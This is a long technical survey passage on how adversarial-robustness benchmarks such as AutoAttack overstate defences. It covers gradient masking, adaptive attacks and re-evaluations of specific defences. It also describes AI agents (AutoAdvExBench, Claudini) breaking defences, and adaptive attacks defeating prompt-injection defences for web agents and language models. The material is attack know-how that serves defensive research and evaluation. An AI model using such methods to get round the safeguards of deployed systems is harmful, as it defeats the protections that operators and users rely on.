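### How a score can rise while robustness stays the same

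Masked gradients can defeat three of AutoAttack's four components, leaving only Square Attack, which works without gradients. Randomness can weaken all four. Suppose that raising one colour value increases the loss with an average slope of +1, but the slope varies between random draws with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw gives the right sign only 58% of the time, compared with 81% for the average of 20 draws and 98% for the average of 100. An attacker can therefore overcome the noise by averaging, but 100 steps with 100 draws each take 20,000 forward and backward passes, about twice as many as the whole of AutoAttack.

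Square Attack has a similar problem with randomised models. It keeps a random change to the input only if the model's output gets worse, but a randomised model's output may get worse just because the model drew different random values the second time.

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier. They froze the classifier and trained only the front end adversarially, for at most one epoch at a learning rate of around one millionth. The combined network was fully differentiable and had a skip connection, so it had none of the usual causes of masked gradients. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered its accuracy by only a few per cent, but an attack that substituted a different gradient on the backward pass succeeded nearly every time.

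Square Attack was partly effective against such a network. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three of them into an ensemble that used one at random for each prediction, which defeated Square Attack too. On CIFAR-10, with adversarially trained classifiers behind the front ends, this ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack. The 90.8% is about 17 points above the best result in RobustBench's zoo. They built the ensemble to expose the test's weakness and did not propose it as a defence.

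A designer can also inflate a score unintentionally. Suppose someone trains 20 equally robust versions of a defence, and any two of them differ on 10% of the 10,000 test pictures. The highest score will be about 0.4 points above the average by luck. Choosing by AutoAttack score also favours any version on which AutoAttack works badly, and a larger test set doesn't correct that.

### Defences that failed a second test

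Several studies have each broken many defences at once. Athalye and colleagues (2018) found masked gradients in seven of nine defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) list other such studies in *AutoAdvExBench*, which broke ten defences in 2017, thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022. They count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

The 2020 study, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, is the most troubling of these because the designers of its thirteen defences had already tried adaptive attacks. Those attacks were evidently not strong enough. A designer whose attack fails has little reason to look for a better one, unlike an outsider who wants to break the defence. Boytsov and colleagues point out that the study also mentioned several models whose robustness AutoAttack had overestimated, and that adaptive attacks reduced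 these models' accuracy to nearly zero.

### Warning signs

An attacker with the weights and gradients can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack should be at least as strong as a black-box one. If the black-box attack does better, the white-box attack is probably following misleading gradients. Square Attack's success against the k-Winners-Take-All model is an example of this. Testers should also try examples transferred from another network, because randomness in the defence can make both Square Attack and white-box attacks fail.

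**Accuracy stays above zero as ε grows.** With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to turn every picture into the same uniform grey. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore predicts that a model without masked gradients will have 0% accuracy under such an attack. Using only the grey picture would leave 10% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, because a deterministic classifier gives it one label, which is correct for a tenth of the images. A working attack should find another permitted picture for those. If accuracy stays above zero at this budget, as it did on some of the ballot-reading networks, the attack is at fault.

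**More steps still help.** Any attack gains a little from a longer run, but the gain should shrink quickly. If accuracy falls by several points when the tester goes from 100 steps to 500, the published figure was measured before the attack had converged. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* argues similarly that switching to a stronger attack shouldn't cause a large drop in accuracy on a truly robust model. It found that accuracy under single-step FGSM was correlated with accuracy under AutoAttack among models that didn't mask their gradients.

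**AutoAttack prints a warning or its components disagree.** When AutoAttack detects a randomised model, it prints a warning that suggests using its version for random defences. Boytsov and colleagues call this warning easy to miss. The standard version doesn't average over the randomness, but the suggested version contains only gradient attacks, so it lacks the one component that could get around masked gradients. The randomness can also be accidental. For example, a model left in training mode may keep switching off units at random (dropout) during the attack.

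The scores for AutoAttack's separate components are also informative. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) examined GAIR-AT, a form of adversarial training that gives some training pictures more weight than others. The model looked robust to PGD and to Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which is AutoAttack's first component, but did much worse under the other three. AutoAttack exposed the masking, which a tester running only the first component would have missed.

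A test can be unreliable even if it shows none of these signs. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) examined defences that generally passed the checks proposed in 2018, including the comparison of black-box with white-box attacks, and argued that they might still mask their gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), later work showed that TRADES, an adversarial training method, also masks gradients under certain settings.

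A more direct check is to plant adversarial examples and see whether the attack finds them. The tester replaces the model's last layer and trains the new layer so that every picture has a differently classified picture close by. The rest of the model stays the same, including anything that might mask the gradients. If the attack misses one of the planted examples, it is too weak for this model.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere": from 62% to 11%

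In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan published a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere". It makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds them all to one network. Classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score the classes, and an operation called CrossMax combines the scores. The published robust accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The defence used no adversarial training and needed only one forward pass.

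When an attack with no limit on ε was started from a blank image with "cat" as the target class, it produced an image with the features of a cat. This was also a reason to believe the result, because robust models often behave this way, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the model with the published code and tested it again. The larger models behind the highest published figures were not available. They first plotted the loss around a test picture, which was full of spikes but became much smoother when they switched off the randomness. They then planted adversarial examples as described above, and the original evaluation's attack passed only 60% of these tests.

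The two causes were the randomness and CrossMax. For each class, CrossMax subtracts the highest scores and then outputs only the third-highest of the layers' resulting scores. If these are 0, −1, −2 and −6, the output is −2. The gradient therefore contains little information about the other layers, and a small step can change which layer supplies the output.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking a copy of the model that took a plain average of the layers' scores, then testing the altered pictures on the real model. The table gives accuracy on 100 test pictures at ε = 8/255, averaged over ten runs.

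| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging the gradient over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning of steps, draws and loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a version of Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

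Plain PGD, a 2017 method, already lowered accuracy by eight points more than AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 13 points more on CIFAR-100, probably because its many steps partly averaged out the noise. On CIFAR-10, removing CrossMax from the attacked copy strengthened the attack more than any other single change. The final figure comes from 100 images, so its standard error is about three points, which is small compared with the 51-point drop.

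The strongest version of PGD used up to 400 steps and up to 100 draws per step, or about 80,000 passes per picture, roughly eight times AutoAttack's maximum. The extra computation would matter for ranking attacks, but not for estimating one model's robustness.

None of the techniques was new. Zhang and colleagues conclude that breaking a defence now mainly requires applying known methods rigorously, so the problem with current evaluations is methodological. They also warn against relying on interpretable gradients, since this model had them and was hardly robust.

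Their own first attempt had a serious error. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 limit from the output of the previous stage rather than from the original picture, so the final perturbations could be ten times too large. Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. In the corrected version, one script saves the altered pictures to disk and a separate script checks them against the original pictures and the original defence. Any re-evaluation should work this way, because an attack that exceeds the limit can make a sound defence look broken.

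### Recent defences that need a closer look

The randomised classifier in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* shows one of the warning signs in its own results. It is built from artificial oscillators that influence their neighbours, and it starts them in random states for each prediction. The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 are:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
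| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 77.90% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack for random models | 76.63% |
| PGD examples transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

The paper points out that Square Attack is weaker than AutoAttack, as expected when gradients are informative, and that longer PGD runs keep finding more adversarial examples. But the strongest attack in the table is the last one, which never used the model's gradients and beat 100-step PGD by 5.5 points. By contrast, on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, adversarial examples made on an undefended network lowered accuracy by only about one point, while white-box PGD lowered it by 37.

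The paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the figure further. Its main comparison is with DiffPure, which scores 71.29% under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. The new model scores below that on the transfer test alone, although nobody ran the same test on DiffPure for this comparison.

Each oscillator in the robust model has two dimensions. With four, clean accuracy rose to 92% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. The paper suggests that the two-dimensional version keeps the oscillators too tightly coupled for an attack to move them separately. The same numbers would appear if the two-dimensional version merely had gradients that are hard to follow, which is known as gradient masking. A tester could make adversarial examples on the four-dimensional network, where the attack clearly works, and try them on the two-dimensional one. If they succeed much more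 often than white-box attacks on the two-dimensional network, masking is the likelier explanation.

The MeanSparse model at the top of Bunzel's list raises a similar question. Its added operation blocks small variations in each feature, so those variations contribute nothing to the gradient. RobustBench's zoo lists the model at 73.10%, which is 2.18 points below its AutoAttack score. That drop is more than ten times what the newer attacks usually achieve on adversarially trained models. Scionis and colleagues did not include MeanSparse among the 30 models on which they tested their teams of attacks. A suitable adaptive test would keep the operation on the forward pass and ignore it on the backward pass, or make adversarial examples on the same network without the operation. Until several groups have tried such attacks, 73.10% is better read as an upper bound that could still fall by more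 than usual.

Older methods of adapting an attack to a defence still work on newer kinds of system. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents that read web-shop pages containing adversarial changes. One simple defence compresses the page image as a JPEG before the agent sees it. The agent's accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression, and 8.3% when the attacker knew and replaced it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. For a defence that adds random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages, so each figure is uncertain by several points, but the drops are much larger than that.

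Language-model defences have the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, found that defences that had held up against fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that there were 12 of these defences and that the attacks combined automated search with human guidance.

### AutoAdvExBench: AI agents that attack defences

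Adaptive attacks have been rare partly because they take an expert's time. The benchmark AutoAdvExBench measures whether AI agents can carry them out. An agent receives the code of a defence, a working forward pass, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within that budget, using any method. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy.

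Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers and used a simple classifier, a language model and manual checks to find 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated libraries or missing documentation. This left a set of 51 implementations from 46 papers. A second set has 24 implementations from a Google self-study course, which rewrote known defences to make them as short and clear as possible. Comparing the two sets shows how much of the difficulty comes from the code rather than from the idea behind the defence.

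General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works in four stages, following the order a human expert would use. The numbers show how many of the 51 real defences Claude Sonnet 3.7 got through each stage:

1. **Run the defence** as a function from a picture to class probabilities: 31.
2. **Make that function differentiable**: 22.
3. **Take one FGSM step** to check that the gradient is useful: 13.
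4. **Extend this to PGD**: 11.

The agent failed on 29 defences before it began the attack itself, 20 of them at the first stage. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks. Other failures came from masked gradients. In one case the agent got past a non-differentiable operation by writing its own gradient, which returned the sum of the input pixels. The code then ran, but the gradient was useless for an attack. Giving the agent a published paper describing how to break the defence didn't help much.

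The final version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), added newer agents:

| Attacker | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

(One chart in the earlier version gives Sonnet 3.5 nine of the 51 real defences, or 17%.) Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the simplified defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real ones, so a test on clean code would not have shown most of that progress.

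These scores date from mid-2025, and the logs on Nicholas Carlini's website stop at Sonnet 3.7, so neither source shows what 2026 models can do. Reading old code, repairing dependencies and rewriting functions are ordinary software tasks, and AI agents have become much better at them since then. The highest possible score is also below 100%, because some of the defences may really be robust. The 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than half of its clean accuracy, so it would count as unbroken even after a good attack.

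### What cheap adaptive attacks would change

The agents in the first version of AutoAdvExBench cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At that price, designers could run an adaptive attack before publishing a defence, and leaderboard maintainers could run one on every entry. *Claudini* argues that automated attack search should be the minimum test for any defence. Its agents reached 100% attack success against Meta-SecAlign-70B, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated methods.

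A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the agent is better at breaking defences. Suppose 900 of 1,000 unusual new defences can be broken. An agent that breaks 40% of those 900 leaves 640 defences standing, of which 540, or 84%, are still breakable. An agent that breaks 95% leaves 145, of which 45, or 31%, are breakable. Surviving the first agent means almost nothing, since it only lowers the chance that a defence is breakable from 90% to 84%. Surviving the second is real evidence, though still far from proof. Leaderboards that use agents should therefore report how often the same agent breaks defences already known to be weak.

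Using an agent to attack defences would make them harder to compare, because the agent may find the trick that breaks one defence and miss it for another, and its next version may do the reverse. It would help to give every defence the same agent and computing budget, and to publish the altered pictures so that anyone could check them with a separate script.

Designers could still fit their defences to the test if agents carried out the attacks. A designer could run the agent every night and keep the version of the defence that it fails to break, so the agent would become a fixed target, as AutoAttack is now. To prevent this, the leaderboard could use an agent that designers can't run themselves, or repeat the test whenever a stronger agent appears. Old results would remain valid as upper bounds on robust accuracy.

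### The case for a fixed test

A fixed attack tests every model in the same way, needs no expert and gives a figure that other researchers can reproduce. It also exposes many bad defences without being adapted to them, including the 13 whose accuracy in Croce and Hein's tests was more than ten points below the published figure. Before AutoAttack, the designers of each defence chose the attack used to test it, and other researchers could not easily spot a poor choice.

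AutoAttack's figures have held up well on ordinary adversarially trained models. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, built ensembles automatically by adding whichever attack gained most per extra step. They ran these ensembles unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench defences and found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had before on 29 of them. That count doesn't measure how large the reductions were, but the stronger attacks of 2024, MALT and PMA, lowered most scores by less than 0.2 points.

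The results of Scionis and colleagues support this and also show where AutoAttack starts to fall short. Across their 30 models, AutoAttack's L∞ score was never more than 1.1 points below that of their largest combination of attacks. The biggest gap was on the model with confidence-calibrated adversarial training, the most unusual of the defences. For L1, the gap on that model was 5.6 points. They object that a tester using AutoAttack alone can't tell whether a high accuracy comes from a strong defence or a weak attack. This is true of any single attack, but the uncertainty is much smaller for a model whose training resembles that of hundreds of others.

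Papers from the second half of 2026 still rely on AutoAttack in different ways. Scionis and colleagues use it as the baseline to beat, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* uses it for its main result, and *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) takes its L1 version of Auto-PGD from the official AutoAttack code. AutoAttack is a reasonable choice for an adversarially trained, deterministic network with no unusual components. A defence that adds randomness, transforms its input, combines several networks or inserts a new operation also needs an adaptive attack, and the higher it scores without adversarial training, the more effort should go into that attack.

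## Going beyond one dataset, one budget and one kind of perturbation

Researchers usually compare attacks and defences using L∞-bounded perturbations, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 4/255 on ImageNet. A ranking that holds across many models on these two tests might not hold on other datasets, at other budgets, or for other kinds of perturbation, such as shifting pixels instead of recolouring them.

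### New images

Papers still use the standard test images. In October 2026, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and one validation image from each ImageNet class. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images to save computation. Reusing images makes papers comparable, but designers who keep whichever methods score well on them gradually tune those methods to the test set.

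Xie and colleagues tested their attack PMA on a million other images. They started from Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million captioned web images, and removed icons, other images without content, and placeholders for missing files. For each remaining image, they computed how quickly the number of nearby images grows with distance in the feature space of CLIP, a model that links images to text. They kept the million images whose values were closest to the median and called the set CC1M.

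The CC1M images have no ImageNet labels, so Xie and colleagues measured "relative robustness", the share of images on which the attack can't change the model's original prediction, right or wrong. For five leading ImageNet models, relative robustness fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test images to below 19% on CC1M, and the models' ranking changed.

AutoAttack was run on 10,000 of the images because the full set would have taken months. The ImageNet columns below show ordinary robust accuracy and the CC1M columns show relative robustness, both in per cent.

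| Model | ImageNet: PGD | ImageNet: PMA | ImageNet: AutoAttack | CC1M: PGD | CC1M: PMA | CC1M: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 67.55 | 58.65 | 58.31 | 29.46 | 17.40 | 16.64 |
| Swin-L | 59.47 | 57.35 | 57.26 | 20.66 | 16.54 | 16.30 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.42 | 56.53 | 56.42 | 20.26 | 16.92 | 16.78 |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 57.87 | 55.94 | 55.86 | 22.76 | 18.00 | 17.58 |
| Swin-B | 57.26 | 54.41 | 54.30 | 22.24 | 16.64 | 16.54 |

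The gap between PGD with cross-entropy and AutoAttack is wider on CC1M than on ImageNet for all five models. PMA's gap to AutoAttack is wider for four of them, but still below 0.8 points, and PMA remains the strongest single attack on every model. The ranking of the weaker attacks is less stable. PGD with the DLR loss was weaker than PGD with cross-entropy on three models on ImageNet, but on only one on CC1M.

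A weak attack also distorts the models' ranking more on the new images. On CC1M, the "Mixing" model is almost seven points ahead of the others under PGD but third under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack scores on CC1M are within 1.3 points of each other, and each has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain.

The number of images can't have caused the fall, because the sample of 10,000 gives figures as low as the full million. Xie and colleagues nevertheless describe the fall as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. The kind of image is a better explanation. Many web photographs show several objects, or something outside ImageNet's thousand classes, so the model's original prediction is often a weak guess that a small change can overturn. The fall therefore doesn't measure how far models or attacks have overfitted to the old test images.

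A better check for overfitting is to use new images of the same classes, collected in the same way as the old ones, such as those in CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-v2. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) included both sets in *OODRobustBench*, a test of 706 robust models on shifted data, along with other variants of the datasets and 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and noise. They attacked the shifted images within the usual budgets, using a faster attack than AutoAttack after checking that it gave similar results.

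Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for L∞ models on CIFAR-10 and 27 points for those on ImageNet. Fog lowered it by 30 points for the CIFAR-10 models. Li and colleagues conclude that the most robust models lose the most, which is true in percentage points, since the leading model fell from 70.7% to 44.4% and a much weaker one from 43.3% to 25.3%. But the leading model kept 63% of its robust accuracy and the weaker one 58%, so the leading model's advantage carried over well.

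Scores on the original and shifted images are strongly correlated, so the standard leaderboard gives a reasonable first guess at how a model will do on shifted images, but the exceptions can be severe. A model trained with a method called HAT lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, while the average model lost nine. It ranks 22nd on the original test and 57th on a combined score for shifted images and unfamiliar attacks. A tester can look for such cases by repeating the comparison on one re-collected dataset and one noisy version of the original images.

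### How the order changes with the budget

Here is an invented example with two models and ten pictures. The second column gives the smallest L∞ change that fools the model on each picture, in units of 1/255.

| | Changes needed | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Model B | 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 13, 14, 15 | 100% | 30% | 30% |

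Model B is ahead at 4/255 and 12/255, but model A is ahead at 8/255. A test at 8/255 scores a picture that needs a change of 9/255 to be misclassified the same as one that needs 15/255, so a designer could win it by raising the change needed for many pictures to just above 8/255.

The ranking of attacks can also depend on the budget. Suppose the smallest successful perturbations that attack P finds on four images are 3/255, 3/255, 9/255 and 9/255, while attack Q finds 5/255 on all four. At a budget of 4/255, P fools the model on two images and Q on none. At 8/255, P still fools it on only two, but Q fools it on all four.

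The curve of robust accuracy against ε shows where such crossings happen, but an average over the curve can hide them. In the table, the average change needed is 6.8 for model A and 8.4 for model B, which doesn't show A's lead at the standard budget. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models mainly by their curves. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found a similar problem with data shifts, where a model's advantage at one strength may not hold when the shift is only slightly stronger.

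If a full curve takes too much computation, a tester can run the comparison at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the standard budget. Results at much larger budgets mean less, because perturbations that large may change what the picture shows.

### The objection that AutoAttack is too easy to detect

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that a perturbation budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large. In their view, a simple detector would catch nearly all of AutoAttack's images, so the benchmark is a poor guide to practical security.

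Their detector computes a Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine patterns, and passes the strength of each pattern to a standard classifier. One version uses only the image, and another uses the network's internal feature maps. They trained the detector on clean and attacked images and counted how often an attack fooled the network and escaped detection. The table gives these rates for the image-only version, with a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) as the classifier.

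| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| PGD | 0% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| AutoAttack | 0% | 11.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| CW | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% |

A detector that guessed at random would miss about half of the attacked images, so this one is almost useless against DeepFool and CW. AutoAttack does no worse than PGD. The contrast is mainly between fixed-budget and minimum-distance attacks. Lorenz and colleagues also tried AutoAttack at smaller budgets and report that it remained easier to detect than DeepFool and CW.

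However, none of these attacks tried to avoid the detector. An attacker who knows about it can include it in the search, for example by maximising

$$L(f(x+\delta),y)-\lambda\,D(x+\delta),$$

where D is the detector's estimate that the image is an attack and λ sets how much avoiding detection matters. A random forest has no useful gradient, so the attacker would need a smooth substitute or a random search. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detection methods in 2017, using attacks designed with the detectors in mind. A fair test would require the attack to fool the classifier and the detector together, and would also count false alarms. In the CIFAR-10 test against AutoAttack, the reported scores imply that the detector flagged about 8% of clean images, if half of the test images were clean.

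The classifier in these experiments was also undefended. DeepFool and CW can fool such a network with a tiny change, but they usually need a larger change to fool a robust network, and larger changes may be easier to detect.

The other reply is that Croce and colleagues set out to measure robustness as accurately as a reasonable amount of computation allows. For that purpose, the permitted changes should leave the content of the picture intact, but they needn't be hard to notice. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants recognised altered images as altered more than 80% of the time at 8/255. Lorenz and colleagues are therefore right that the benchmark doesn't model a stealthy attacker, but that doesn't make it a bad measure of a classifier's robustness.

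PGD and AutoAttack became easier to detect on larger images, while detection of DeepFool and CW changed little. An attack's success on CIFAR-10 against a system with a detector is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on photographs of normal size.

### Other kinds of change

An L∞ budget rules out many changes that would leave a horse recognisable, such as shifting the picture by one pixel. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at twenty strengths each. Three types limit the size of the change, measured by the L1, L2 and L∞ norms respectively. The others include StAdv, which moves pixels slightly; an elastic attack, which warps the picture smoothly; ReColor, which alters colours consistently; and two attacks on the compressed JPEG version of the image.

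Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so a plain average would mix the quality of the defence with the difficulty of the attack. Dai and colleagues therefore divided a model's accuracy under each attack P by that of a small network trained against exactly that attack:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\mathrm{avg}}=100\cdot\operatorname*{mean}_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\mathrm{worst}}=100\cdot\min_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

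If the specially trained networks reach 50% against each of two attacks and a general defence reaches 40% and 5%, the defence's ratios are 80 and 10, so its average score is 45 and its worst-case score is 10.

The best average score was 67.8, for a model trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks with additional data. The method of Rebuffi and colleagues, which led RobustBench at the time, ranked second when trained against L2 attacks but seventh when trained against L∞ attacks, using the same architecture both times. The three models with the highest worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average score. The highest worst-case score was 3.3, and all 16 models did worse than random guessing against at least one attack.

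That last result depends heavily on the range of attack strengths. The L∞ attacks go up to 0.1, about three times the usual budget, and a single very strong attack can determine the minimum. The average ranking and the separate results for each attack type are therefore more informative for most comparisons.

Some methods that raise L∞ scores did not improve robustness in general. In experiments with a perceptual training attack, which limits changes in a network's features instead of in pixel values, small ResNets scored higher than large ones. Adding a million synthetic images improved average robustness but not worst-case robustness, which fell noticeably against StAdv and ReColor. A defence can therefore rank high on the leaderboard because of techniques that do little against other kinds of perturbation.

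OODRobustBench also reports large changes in rank. A 2020 model trained with hypersphere embedding, which places features and class weights on a sphere, ranked 70th on the standard L∞ test but third on the combined score. Its robust accuracy on shifted images was ordinary. It rose because it averaged 46.2% against six unfamiliar attacks, while models with similar standard scores averaged about 28% to 32%. A mixture of two networks by Bai and colleagues also did well against these attacks, averaging 46.7%. Both designs are unusual enough to need an adaptive test before anyone relies on their rank.

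A tester can check for this kind of narrowness by adding three attacks: one in another norm, one that moves pixels and one that changes colours. No pixel budget guarantees that moving pixels or changing colours preserves the label, so people should check a sample of the altered pictures. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports such a check for an attack that lays geometric patterns over pictures. Six participants sorted the altered pictures into ten classes with an average accuracy above 93% at every difficulty level, so the objects were still recognisable.

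### How many perturbations break a model

Robust accuracy only measures whether an attack found an adversarial example for each picture. A defence that removed 99% of the successful perturbations around every picture would still score 0% if the attack found one of the remaining 1% each time. Olivier and Raj (2023) proposed adversarial sparsity in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* to measure how rare successful perturbations are.

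For L∞ attacks, the sparsity measurement starts by raising or lowering each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 numbers by the full budget, in a random direction. The attacker can then choose the direction for m of the numbers, picked at random, while the rest stay fixed. Sparsity is the smallest m with which the attack succeeds, averaged over about 100 random starts. A higher value means successful perturbations are rarer.

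With ten numbers instead of 3,072, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of directions. If 32 of them fool the model and are spread evenly, about one in every 32 combinations should succeed. Each free choice doubles the number of combinations an attacker can reach, so the attacker needs about five. In general, with n numbers and k successful combinations spread randomly, sparsity is close to n − log₂ k. On real networks the successful combinations may be clustered, so sparsity is only a rough guide to how many there are.

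| CIFAR-10 model | Robust accuracy | L∞ sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 57 |
| The same with JPEG compression | 0% | 81 |
| ResNet-18 with PGD adversarial training | 47.2% | 277 |
| WideResNet-70-16 by Rebuffi and colleagues | 65.8% | 202 |

The JPEG compression defence has no robust accuracy against strong attacks, but it raises sparsity from 57 to 81. Olivier and Raj take this as evidence that it blocks some perturbations rather than only hiding gradients. They used a differentiable version of JPEG, which makes hidden gradients less likely, but they measured sparsity with a modified PGD, so measured sparsity would also rise if that attack missed perturbations that work. In the L2 norm, the same defence slightly lowered sparsity.

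The WideResNet has higher robust accuracy than the adversarially trained ResNet-18 but lower sparsity. The lower sparsity doesn't show that more perturbations break it, because Olivier and Raj measure sparsity only on pictures where the model fails, and a better model may fail only on the hardest ones. Suppose an old model fails on four pictures with sparsities of 100, 200, 300 and 400, an average of 250. A new model that withstands the attack on the last two and has the same sparsity on the others is better, but its average is 150. A fair comparison would use only pictures on which both models fail.

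Sparsity also remains informative at budgets where robust accuracy has reached zero. At large L2 budgets, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had more than five times the sparsity of an undefended one, though both had almost no robust accuracy. The measure could also help researchers who compare attacks to identify hard test images, because an attack has to search more efficiently when few perturbations succeed.

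### How much room is left on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues, whose small study found that roughly 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fit their label, looked for the limit of robust accuracy in two ways. They first trained models of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula for the loss under attack. With perfectly realistic synthetic images, it takes the form

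$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms disappear and the loss approaches E. Converted to accuracy, this limit is close to 90%.

They then took the 2,629 test pictures that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack and showed the attacked versions to three members of their team and GPT-4. Assuming people would correctly label every picture the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, almost the same as the formula's limit. The agreement is striking, but the formula extrapolates far beyond the models they trained, and three colleagues are a very small sample.

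The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked versions of the 2,629 pictures and 25 points more on the clean versions. This means they would have made about 300 of the roughly 950 errors implied by the 90.46% even without an attack. The 90.46% also doesn't measure human robust accuracy, because AutoAttack made the pictures to fool a network and didn't search for changes that fool people.

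Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 pictures invalid. In 39% of them, the model and most of the people agreed on a wrong class, and the rest showed nothing clearly. Excluding all 727 raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human average to 96.46%.

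The adjusted scores can't be used as a new leaderboard. The judges only saw pictures the model had failed on, so removing some of them could only raise its score. An attack on another model would produce different pictures, and some that are valid for one model may be invalid for the other, so each model needs its own check.

Later evidence supports the concern but is much more limited. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience that saw two attacked pictures and a short list of classes, and chose the same wrong labels as the model. Because the audience saw only two pictures and had a restricted choice of labels, the result shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

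The best CIFAR-10 models score around 73% to 75%, still about 15 points below the estimated human average. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined where this gap might come from. They started from random noise and changed it until a network assigned more than 90% probability to a chosen class, then measured the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. A set that spreads in almost every direction comes close to any picture, so a small change to the picture is enough to reach the set.

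Across 18 networks, the more robust had fewer such directions, but even the best were far from the figure for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues probably overstate the difference from human vision, because people also recognise drawings and noisy pictures, which a set of ordinary photographs doesn't include. The correlation with robustness doesn't depend on that comparison.

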